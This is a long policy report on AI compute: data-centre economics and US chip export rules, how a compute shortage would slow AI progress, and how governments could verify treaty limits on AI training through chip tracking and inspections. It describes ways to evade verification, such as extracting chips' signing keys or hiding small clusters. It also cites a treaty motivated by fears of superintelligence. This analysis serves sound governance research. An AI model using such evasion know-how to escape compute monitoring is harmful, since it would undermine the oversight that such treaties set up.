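*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, models the finances of data centres in different countries. The model includes construction, computers, running costs, taxes, revenue and the time needed to open. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt site in the United States more than $500 million over its life, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. The UAE and the United States rank highest, mainly because large projects open fastest there. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany comes last.

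In the same model, a moderate tariff on servers does about a third as much damage as a year's delay, so a licence requirement that holds up a site for four months would do roughly as much damage as the tariff. However, a developer can apply for the licence while the building is under construction, and the wait does little damage if the licence arrives before the building is ready.

| Region | Main attractions | Main problems | US approval for advanced chips, early December 2026 |
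|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Energy, state money, fast construction | War, ties to China, few local users | Licence required, even for American companies |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand | Demand from Singapore and, until now, China | Suspected smuggling | Licence required, except for American companies |
| Europe | Rich customers, close ties to the US | Slow grid connections in many places | Most countries need no general licence |
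| India | Very large market | Slower construction than in the US or UAE | No general licence needed |

In every region, Chinese ownership or large-scale Chinese use brings back the need for a licence.

In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, within a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* cites the developers' claim that it is the largest such project outside the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. G42's allowance is at most about a tenth of what a one-gigawatt site can hold, so the campus depends on further licences for G42 or its American partners. The Iran war also threatens the project. In the Carnegie model, a delay of a year and a half would drop the UAE to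 fourth place.

Singapore has little spare land or power, so Malaysia meets some of its demand for data centres. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*, this demand helped Malaysia add 210 megawatts of capacity. The November rule could make local and Chinese operators there much less competitive, since their American rivals don't need the new licence. It may therefore change who owns the region's data centres more than how many there are. Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

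Europe has easier access to chips but has built little. In 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would hold about as many chips as one large American site. India has more to gain from faster construction. If it cut a year from its timelines, it would rise from fifth to second in the Carnegie ranking.

### Is renting enough for countries with little compute?

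Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that foreign governments support in their national interest. These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of the hardware. A government that wants its own compute may therefore end up subsidising a private data centre, and it needs a contract that gives its hospitals, universities or army priority in a shortage.

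For most purposes, a country doesn't need to own chips. A hospital or a bank can use a model over the internet and pay only for what it uses. A small national data centre would usually cost more per answer, because a large cloud company keeps its machines busier and buys them more cheaply. Some data must stay in the country for legal or military reasons, but a cloud company can often store and process it locally.

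The drawback is that a supplier can end the service overnight. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara lost access to its email, though it had broken no Indian law. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in India. The November rule is a larger example, since it gives Chinese companies' suppliers 90 days to obtain licences for services that had been legal.

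Owning chips protects a country for a while if the United States stops selling more. The chips keep working, and the country can run openly available models on them without a foreign company's permission. But chips age within a few years, and the owner still needs foreign spare parts and software updates. US rules also apply to chips after they leave the United States, including when an owner sells them to a neighbour or changes their use. A country would need its own chip industry to escape this dependence, and even China hasn't managed that.

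Most countries therefore seem better off keeping a modest local reserve of compute for essential services and contracting with several cloud companies than trying to own all the compute they use. The reserve wouldn't be enough to train a leading model, but few of these countries could afford to train one.

### Export widely or build at home?

Supporters of exports think countries will depend on whichever supplier reaches them first. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that American companies' sales abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals. The US government still says it wants other countries to adopt American technology, including in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses the administration's new official term for AI.

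Chinese competition is a weak reason for haste now, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export. Countries that can't get Nvidia chips this year will mostly have to wait or rent. Competition will become a stronger reason if Chinese output grows enough to leave chips for export.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a different case for building abroad. They argue that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that allies should combine their electricity, money and supply chains. They are less keen on authoritarian hosts, which could use the compute for repression or military power.

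Those who want to keep data centres at home worry about smuggling and security. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may become targets for adversaries seeking to harm a rival. An overseas site can also give a foreign government physical access to the machines that hold a leading model's weights. President Trump took the strictest position on 20 November, when he said "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", arguing that China would take them. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials, so it is unclear whether this will become policy.

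The administration is also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS normally drafts chip controls. McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted. A developer planning a site in Malaysia or the Gulf has to allow for further sudden changes.

How much the United States gives up by exporting AI chips depends on whether chips or electricity are the tighter limit. While chips are the tighter limit, a data centre in Abu Dhabi mostly uses chips that would have gone to another site, often an American one. If US electricity becomes the tighter limit in 2027 or 2028, chips that would sit idle in Virginia for lack of power could be used abroad, and a ban on foreign sites would reduce the world's AI compute as well as change where it is located.

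## How much would a shortage of computing power slow AI?

A shortage of computing power would slow AI progress but not stop it. If the compute available to developers doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the progress that now takes three years would probably take four to six. The range is wide because researchers disagree about how much improvements in algorithms depend on compute. The largest developers could postpone a slowdown until sometime between 2028 and 2030 by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

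### Growing faster than the world's supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to the systems that choose adverts and videos for social media users.

The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025.

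OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they have about five years before they hold most of the world's compute and can grow no faster than the total. That assumes the total triples every year, but chip sales have recently grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at that rate, the two companies would reach an 80% share in three years, or sooner if their main rivals grew as fast as they did.

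Money limits how fast the world's supply of computing power can grow. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that spending would have to more than double every year for compute to keep quadrupling, even though chips keep improving. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

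Compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's AI compute triples in one year, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. If no chips fail, total compute still grows 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold over the next three years. A slowdown to about twofold growth a year is therefore realistic, and could happen without a war or an export ban.

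### Longer waits for each expansion

Larger amounts of compute also take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at different levels of spending.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
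| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, a tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. This slows growth if investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

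Investors have so far kept funding compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on it in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Developers can also protect their largest training runs from a shortage for a year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their existing compute. The current shortages of memory and chip factories show that lead times are a real constraint, but a five-year delay would happen only if investors became much more cautious than they are now.

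### From compute to progress

Developers also make progress by using compute better. With better algorithms and training data, they can reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency

If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, 10,000 chips can do what 20,000 did before, so effective compute doubles.

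Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 1,700-fold in three years. If compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the same gain takes

3 × ln 12 / ln 6 ≈ 4.2 years

If algorithmic progress also slows to twofold a year, effective compute grows only fourfold a year, and a gain that would take three years at twelvefold annual growth takes about 5.4 years (3 × ln 12 / ln 4).

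The threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mainly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. If algorithms improved tenfold a year regardless of compute, and the growth of compute halved, three years of progress would take only 3.7 years. If algorithms improved twofold a year, the same progress would take 4.5 years.

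### Would algorithms improve more slowly too?

One reason to expect a shortage to slow algorithmic progress is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Small tests need little compute but can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

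Some inventions also save more compute as models grow. Researchers measure this saving with the compute-equivalent gain, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines as the compute an old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute a new method needs. One experiment compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's gain was 6.3-fold in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the gain would be over 20,000-fold.

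If most inventions are like this, much of what looks like algorithmic progress is a result of using more compute, and would slow if compute grew more slowly. But the 20,000-fold figure comes from extending the trend far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used about 10¹⁸ operations. Other inventions help networks of every size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

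Better data may matter more than either kind of invention. Developers now filter their training text carefully and generate some of it with other models. Epoch AI thinks this could explain much of the recent gain in efficiency. A company short of chips can still improve its data, though generating data with a large model also takes compute.

Scarcity can also push researchers to save compute. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3. A company with few chips has more reason to try a risky new method and loses less if a training run fails.

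However, companies with plenty of compute made most of the biggest advances. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Companies with more compute can also adopt DeepSeek's published methods and use them on far more chips. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can do well with less compute, but it doesn't show that researchers as a whole would find better algorithms faster if everyone had less. A shortage would therefore probably slow progress in algorithms somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

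### A forecast based on task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the case in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. Becker works at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

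The forecast rests on two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

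In this model, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the equations only if F is a power law. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate halves the time horizon's. In the example above, compute growth slows from two doublings a year to one, so three years of progress takes six.

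Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods to train models of several sizes. If the theory is right, a tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by about the same factor at every size and in both families. This was roughly true over four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how well each developer had balanced model size with training data.

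The test is fairly weak, since it uses only two families and infers most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also shrank a little for the largest models. If that continued, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under these projections, AI would complete half of all month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, the date on the old trend, and 80% of them seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the 80% goal because more of the progress towards it falls in the period of slower growth.

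METR (2026) warns that an AI's time horizon doesn't mean that companies can hand over all tasks of that length to it. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. A shortage might therefore delay AI's effect on many jobs by longer than it delays growth in time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues also considered the contribution of human researchers, who can keep having ideas when compute is short. With this included, and using rough figures for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so three years of progress takes about 5.5 years.

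The assumption about algorithmic progress matters even more in a sudden crisis. A war over Taiwan that removed 90% of new AI chips for two years would leave the average developer eight or nine months behind the recent trend if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, but about 19 months behind if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute.

### China as a test

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, so the gap between their models gives some idea of how much a shortage slows AI. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about a seventh of the world's AI compute, or roughly a fifth of the amount located in the United States. The difference between individual companies is often larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models,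 said in January that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

The effective-compute formula gives the lag to expect if both sides have equally good algorithms and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year.

| Compute disadvantage | Lag if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Lag if they improve 10-fold a year |
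|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 15 months |

The measured lag is at the short end of this range. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap varying between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months.

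CAISI (2026) gave the models nine tests, estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, and checked when American models had first reached DeepSeek V4's level. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it chose the tests before seeing any scores and included some that weren't public. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 seemed only about two months behind. Companies tend to tune their models for well-known tests, so the unpublished ones are probably a better guide.

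Some other reports put the gap between American and Chinese AI at only a few percent. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index gave the best American model a lead of 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

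Such percentages depend heavily on which test is used. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

Opinions also differed about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It beat the leading American models in a test of website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its release as the end of the American advantage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind the leading American models, and more likely six. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American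 models completed 28.5.

When the leading AI models improve faster, a follower can be fewer months behind them even if the gap in ability stays the same. Since January 2026, the best openly available models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months, so they must have improved faster recently.

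### How Chinese developers kept up

Chinese developers have made up for some of their missing compute by copying. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with much less compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it did so and catch up. A follower avoids repeating the leader's failed experiments, but it still needs time and chips to train a new model.

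Distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger one, saves more computing power. DeepSeek used it to train smaller models to reason like its R1 model. On problems from a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

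Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It works less well for small models, and developers still need their own trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning. American companies can also keep their best models private. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said in January that the gap might be widening because the public doesn't see those models.

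Training one good model uses chips for only a few months, so the shortage affects Chinese companies most when they have to serve many users every day. Lin said that meeting daily demand already used most of the compute available to Chinese developers, leaving little for research.

According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese companies can reduce this burden by releasing their models' weights, because customers can then run the models on their own machines. But the companies give up some of the income that could have paid for more compute.

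In November 2026, the US government restricted the renting of chips abroad and American AI companies acted against distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Results over the next year should show how much Chinese developers relied on American models and rented chips.

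China's experience suggests that a large shortage in one country delays its developers by months, as long as companies elsewhere keep advancing. It is a poor guide to a worldwide shortage, because Chinese developers have benefited from discoveries that American companies made with far more compute. If those companies were short of chips too, they would make fewer discoveries for anyone to copy.

### When AI does the research

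AI systems are starting to speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports signs of this in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex contributors completed very demanding tasks on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Some researchers think chips could become less of a limit if AI systems do AI research themselves. The systems would find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, with little new hardware. People in the field call this a software intelligence explosion. Each round of improvement would make the next one faster if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms, but the process would slow down if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

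Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such explosion will happen, so their forecast would be too slow if one began. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on algorithms, thinks a lack of compute would probably prevent the most extreme version, because researchers would still need large experiments. But he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in algorithms within a year at about 15%.

AI systems that do research need chips to run, unlike human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues' rough figures for OpenAI imply that halving the compute for experiments reduces the total research effort by about 20% if people do the research. If AI systems do it on the same supply of chips, halving that supply halves both the number of AI researchers and the compute for their experiments, so the research effort falls by 50%. Better algorithms could offset some of this loss by letting each chip run more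 AI researchers.

Using AI to do AI research may speed up progress and also make a shortage of computing power more damaging. It would probably favor the companies with the most chips, because they could run more AI researchers than their rivals. The gap between American and Chinese models could then grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

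## Could governments use the chip supply chain to limit AI deliberately?

Governments could use the chip supply chain to slow or supervise AI if the United States and China agreed to. They could start almost immediately to inspect large data centres and record where new chips go. But they can't yet reliably check from a distance what a chip is doing, and they would probably miss small hidden sites.

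Limiting AI through chips depends on the supply chain being narrow. A government can't watch everyone who writes AI software, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and nearly all of those come from TSMC's factories.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

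Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so smaller owners could do little harm with today's methods.

### From the factory to the data centre

The first step is to count chips as they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could check each factory's figures against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a packaging plant received 800,000 HBM stacks and each chip used eight, it should ship about 100,000 chips, less the rejects.

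Governments would then track where the chips go. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of owners and locations in less than a year. Owners might lie, so several proposals add a location check, in which a server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

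The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its reply. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another computer in Singapore and move the chip elsewhere. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to resist a determined government were at least two years away. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari still classed them as needing research. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that location checks backed by inspections would help catch smugglers at a feasible cost but have significant shortcomings.

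The US Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to make exporters protect advanced chips against diversion, for example through location checks or inspections. The House had added the act to the annual defence bill by 8 December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

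The chip industry's main US association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

The third step is to inspect data centres. Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a site's declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. The visits also have to be unexpected. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Act mentions only "periodic" audits, which could give an owner time to move chips in or out.

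Undeclared sites are harder to monitor because they must first be found. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large a site must be for satellites to find it. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

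That gap is serious because 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in about a month. Tracking new chips is therefore more reliable than searching for buildings.

### Checking what the chips do

The last step is to enforce limits on use, which requires distinguishing training from inference. In data centres whose owners cooperate, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this against an owner who disguises the work.

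Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical limit on how fast groups of chips can communicate with each other. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give the group a very slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, since the model sends out only text. It would be of little use in a large training run spread over many groups, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data.

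Another method is to record a data centre's traffic with the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. Inspectors could later use the record to check whether the chips did what the owner said. The record wouldn't help them find chips that the owner never declared.

The table draws mainly on the ratings by Ansari and by Scher and Thiergart.

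| Step | Possible now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Watching for new factories, analysing trade data | Regular factory inspections | Ruling out a secret flaw built into a chip |
| Track them | Using sales and customs records | A full registry, location checks by software | Location checks that a government can't fake |
| Inspect data centres | Visits, cameras, satellite searches for large sites | Combining several kinds of evidence | Finding small, deliberately hidden sites |
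| Limit their use | Switching chips off under supervision | Slow links between groups of chips | Tamper-proof meters, proof of how a developer trained a model |

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least ready. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work began now, these meters would become common between 2032 and 2034. Until then, inspectors would need close access to the machines, which companies and armies would resist.

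### Concentrated or resilient supply?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. Chips could spread too widely to track, or developers could learn to train large models on many small clusters. A company could also release a dangerous model that anyone can copy. Barnett says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so recommends acting early.

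Part of this advice is to keep the chip supply chain concentrated. Barnett would allow chipmaking machines only into countries likely to accept inspections later, and would have small buyers rent computing power from large, easily tracked data centres instead of owning chips. Barnett helped write the draft treaty, and Scher and Thiergart were at the same institute when they wrote their study, so agreement among the three works is weaker support than it seems.

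Governments are subsidising new chip factories to avoid depending on a few sites in Taiwan. This conflicts less than it appears to with using the supply chain to limit AI, because the number of governments and companies involved matters more than the number of factories. A TSMC factory in Arizona gives inspectors another site to visit, but it belongs to the same company, and any agreement would need the United States anyway. It would also let supervised production continue if Taiwan's factories stopped.

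China's separate supply chain is a bigger problem. Huawei should make the equivalent of only about 880,000 H100s in 2026, but that is enough for 880 clusters of 1,000. Other countries can't count those chips as they leave the factory unless China lets inspectors in. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that export controls are unintentionally speeding up the growth of China's chip industry. Ansari cites a theoretical model in which very strict controls backfire this way, while very lax ones let evasion continue.

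Restrictions on EUV machines help keep advanced chipmaking in a few places, as Barnett wants. Restrictions on finished chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, but they also reduce the number of foreign chips that inspectors would have to find in China. Lifting the chip restrictions might not restore China's dependence on foreign suppliers, since the Chinese government blocked most H200 imports after Washington approved them.

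### Trust and bargaining

Trade conflict also gives each side reasons to hide its chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that China stopped submitting machines to the public Top500 ranking in 2022, after its supercomputer announcements had often led to US sanctions. The chip controls may have made owners even more secretive, especially those with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An agreement might need an amnesty for these chips, because declaring them would otherwise mean admitting to a crime under US law.

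Chip export controls could give Washington something to offer in return for inspections. But when the U.S. and Chinese governments began to discuss AI talks in May 2026, some experts thought the talks required tight controls and others thought they required looser ones, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China won't accept real constraints while it thinks it can catch up, and that nobody could verify an agreement even if China accepted one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, partly because smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* is more hopeful about cooperation, and points out that China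 can bargain with its large market and its own export controls.

Barnett responds to doubts about verification by citing the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can accept such checks, but they are weaker evidence that checks would work for AI chips, which are easier to hide than long-range missiles and have far more ordinary uses.

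Access to chips could also persuade other countries to join. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Possible controls include a chip registry and regular audits. The approach would work best while countries had no other good source of chips.

### Objections and replies

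One objection is that governments could abuse the system. A registry shows who owns important computing power, and a government that can switch chips off remotely can threaten any country that imports them. Authoritarian governments could use the same powers against critics, and large AI companies could use the rules to keep out competitors.

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check shows only a chip's approximate region, not what it is computing. That is a fair defence of the Act, but checks under a treaty limiting training would need to reveal much more. Some engineers propose chips that would carry out an order only if several governments approved it, though nobody has worked out a detailed design.

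Scher and colleagues argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. This argument will persuade only people who already think companies are close to building such technology.

Another objection is that millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues accept that this doesn't solve the problem, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not their share of the total. They would combine compulsory declarations with searches by intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers.

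Better algorithms are the hardest problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the low end, a result that now takes 16 H100s five years would take them about two months with the algorithms available three years from now. At the high end, it would take them a month with the algorithms available in one year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

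Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more capable general AI. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. This would severely restrict science, and it would become much harder to enforce if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### How a limit differs from a shortage

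A chip shortage delays dangerous abilities along with useful ones, but it doesn't make any model safer. Developers may even cut safety research to protect their largest training runs, and they can carry on as before once chip production meets demand.

The draft treaty would do almost the reverse. It would stop the largest training runs but let customers keep using existing models on as many monitored chips as the world could make. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the limit only once safety researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems of controlling AI and experts agree that their methods work. They think this could take decades.

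These conditions are vague, and governments could disagree about whether researchers had met them. If chip production continued during the halt, developers would also have far more compute when it ended and could suddenly scale up training.

Barnett points out that governments could use the same inspections for milder rules, such as requiring developers to train large models with certain safety methods. Developers would then have a direct reason to do the safety work. But a rule that let them proceed after passing a safety test would need a test that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is too immature to verify many of an AI system's most important properties.
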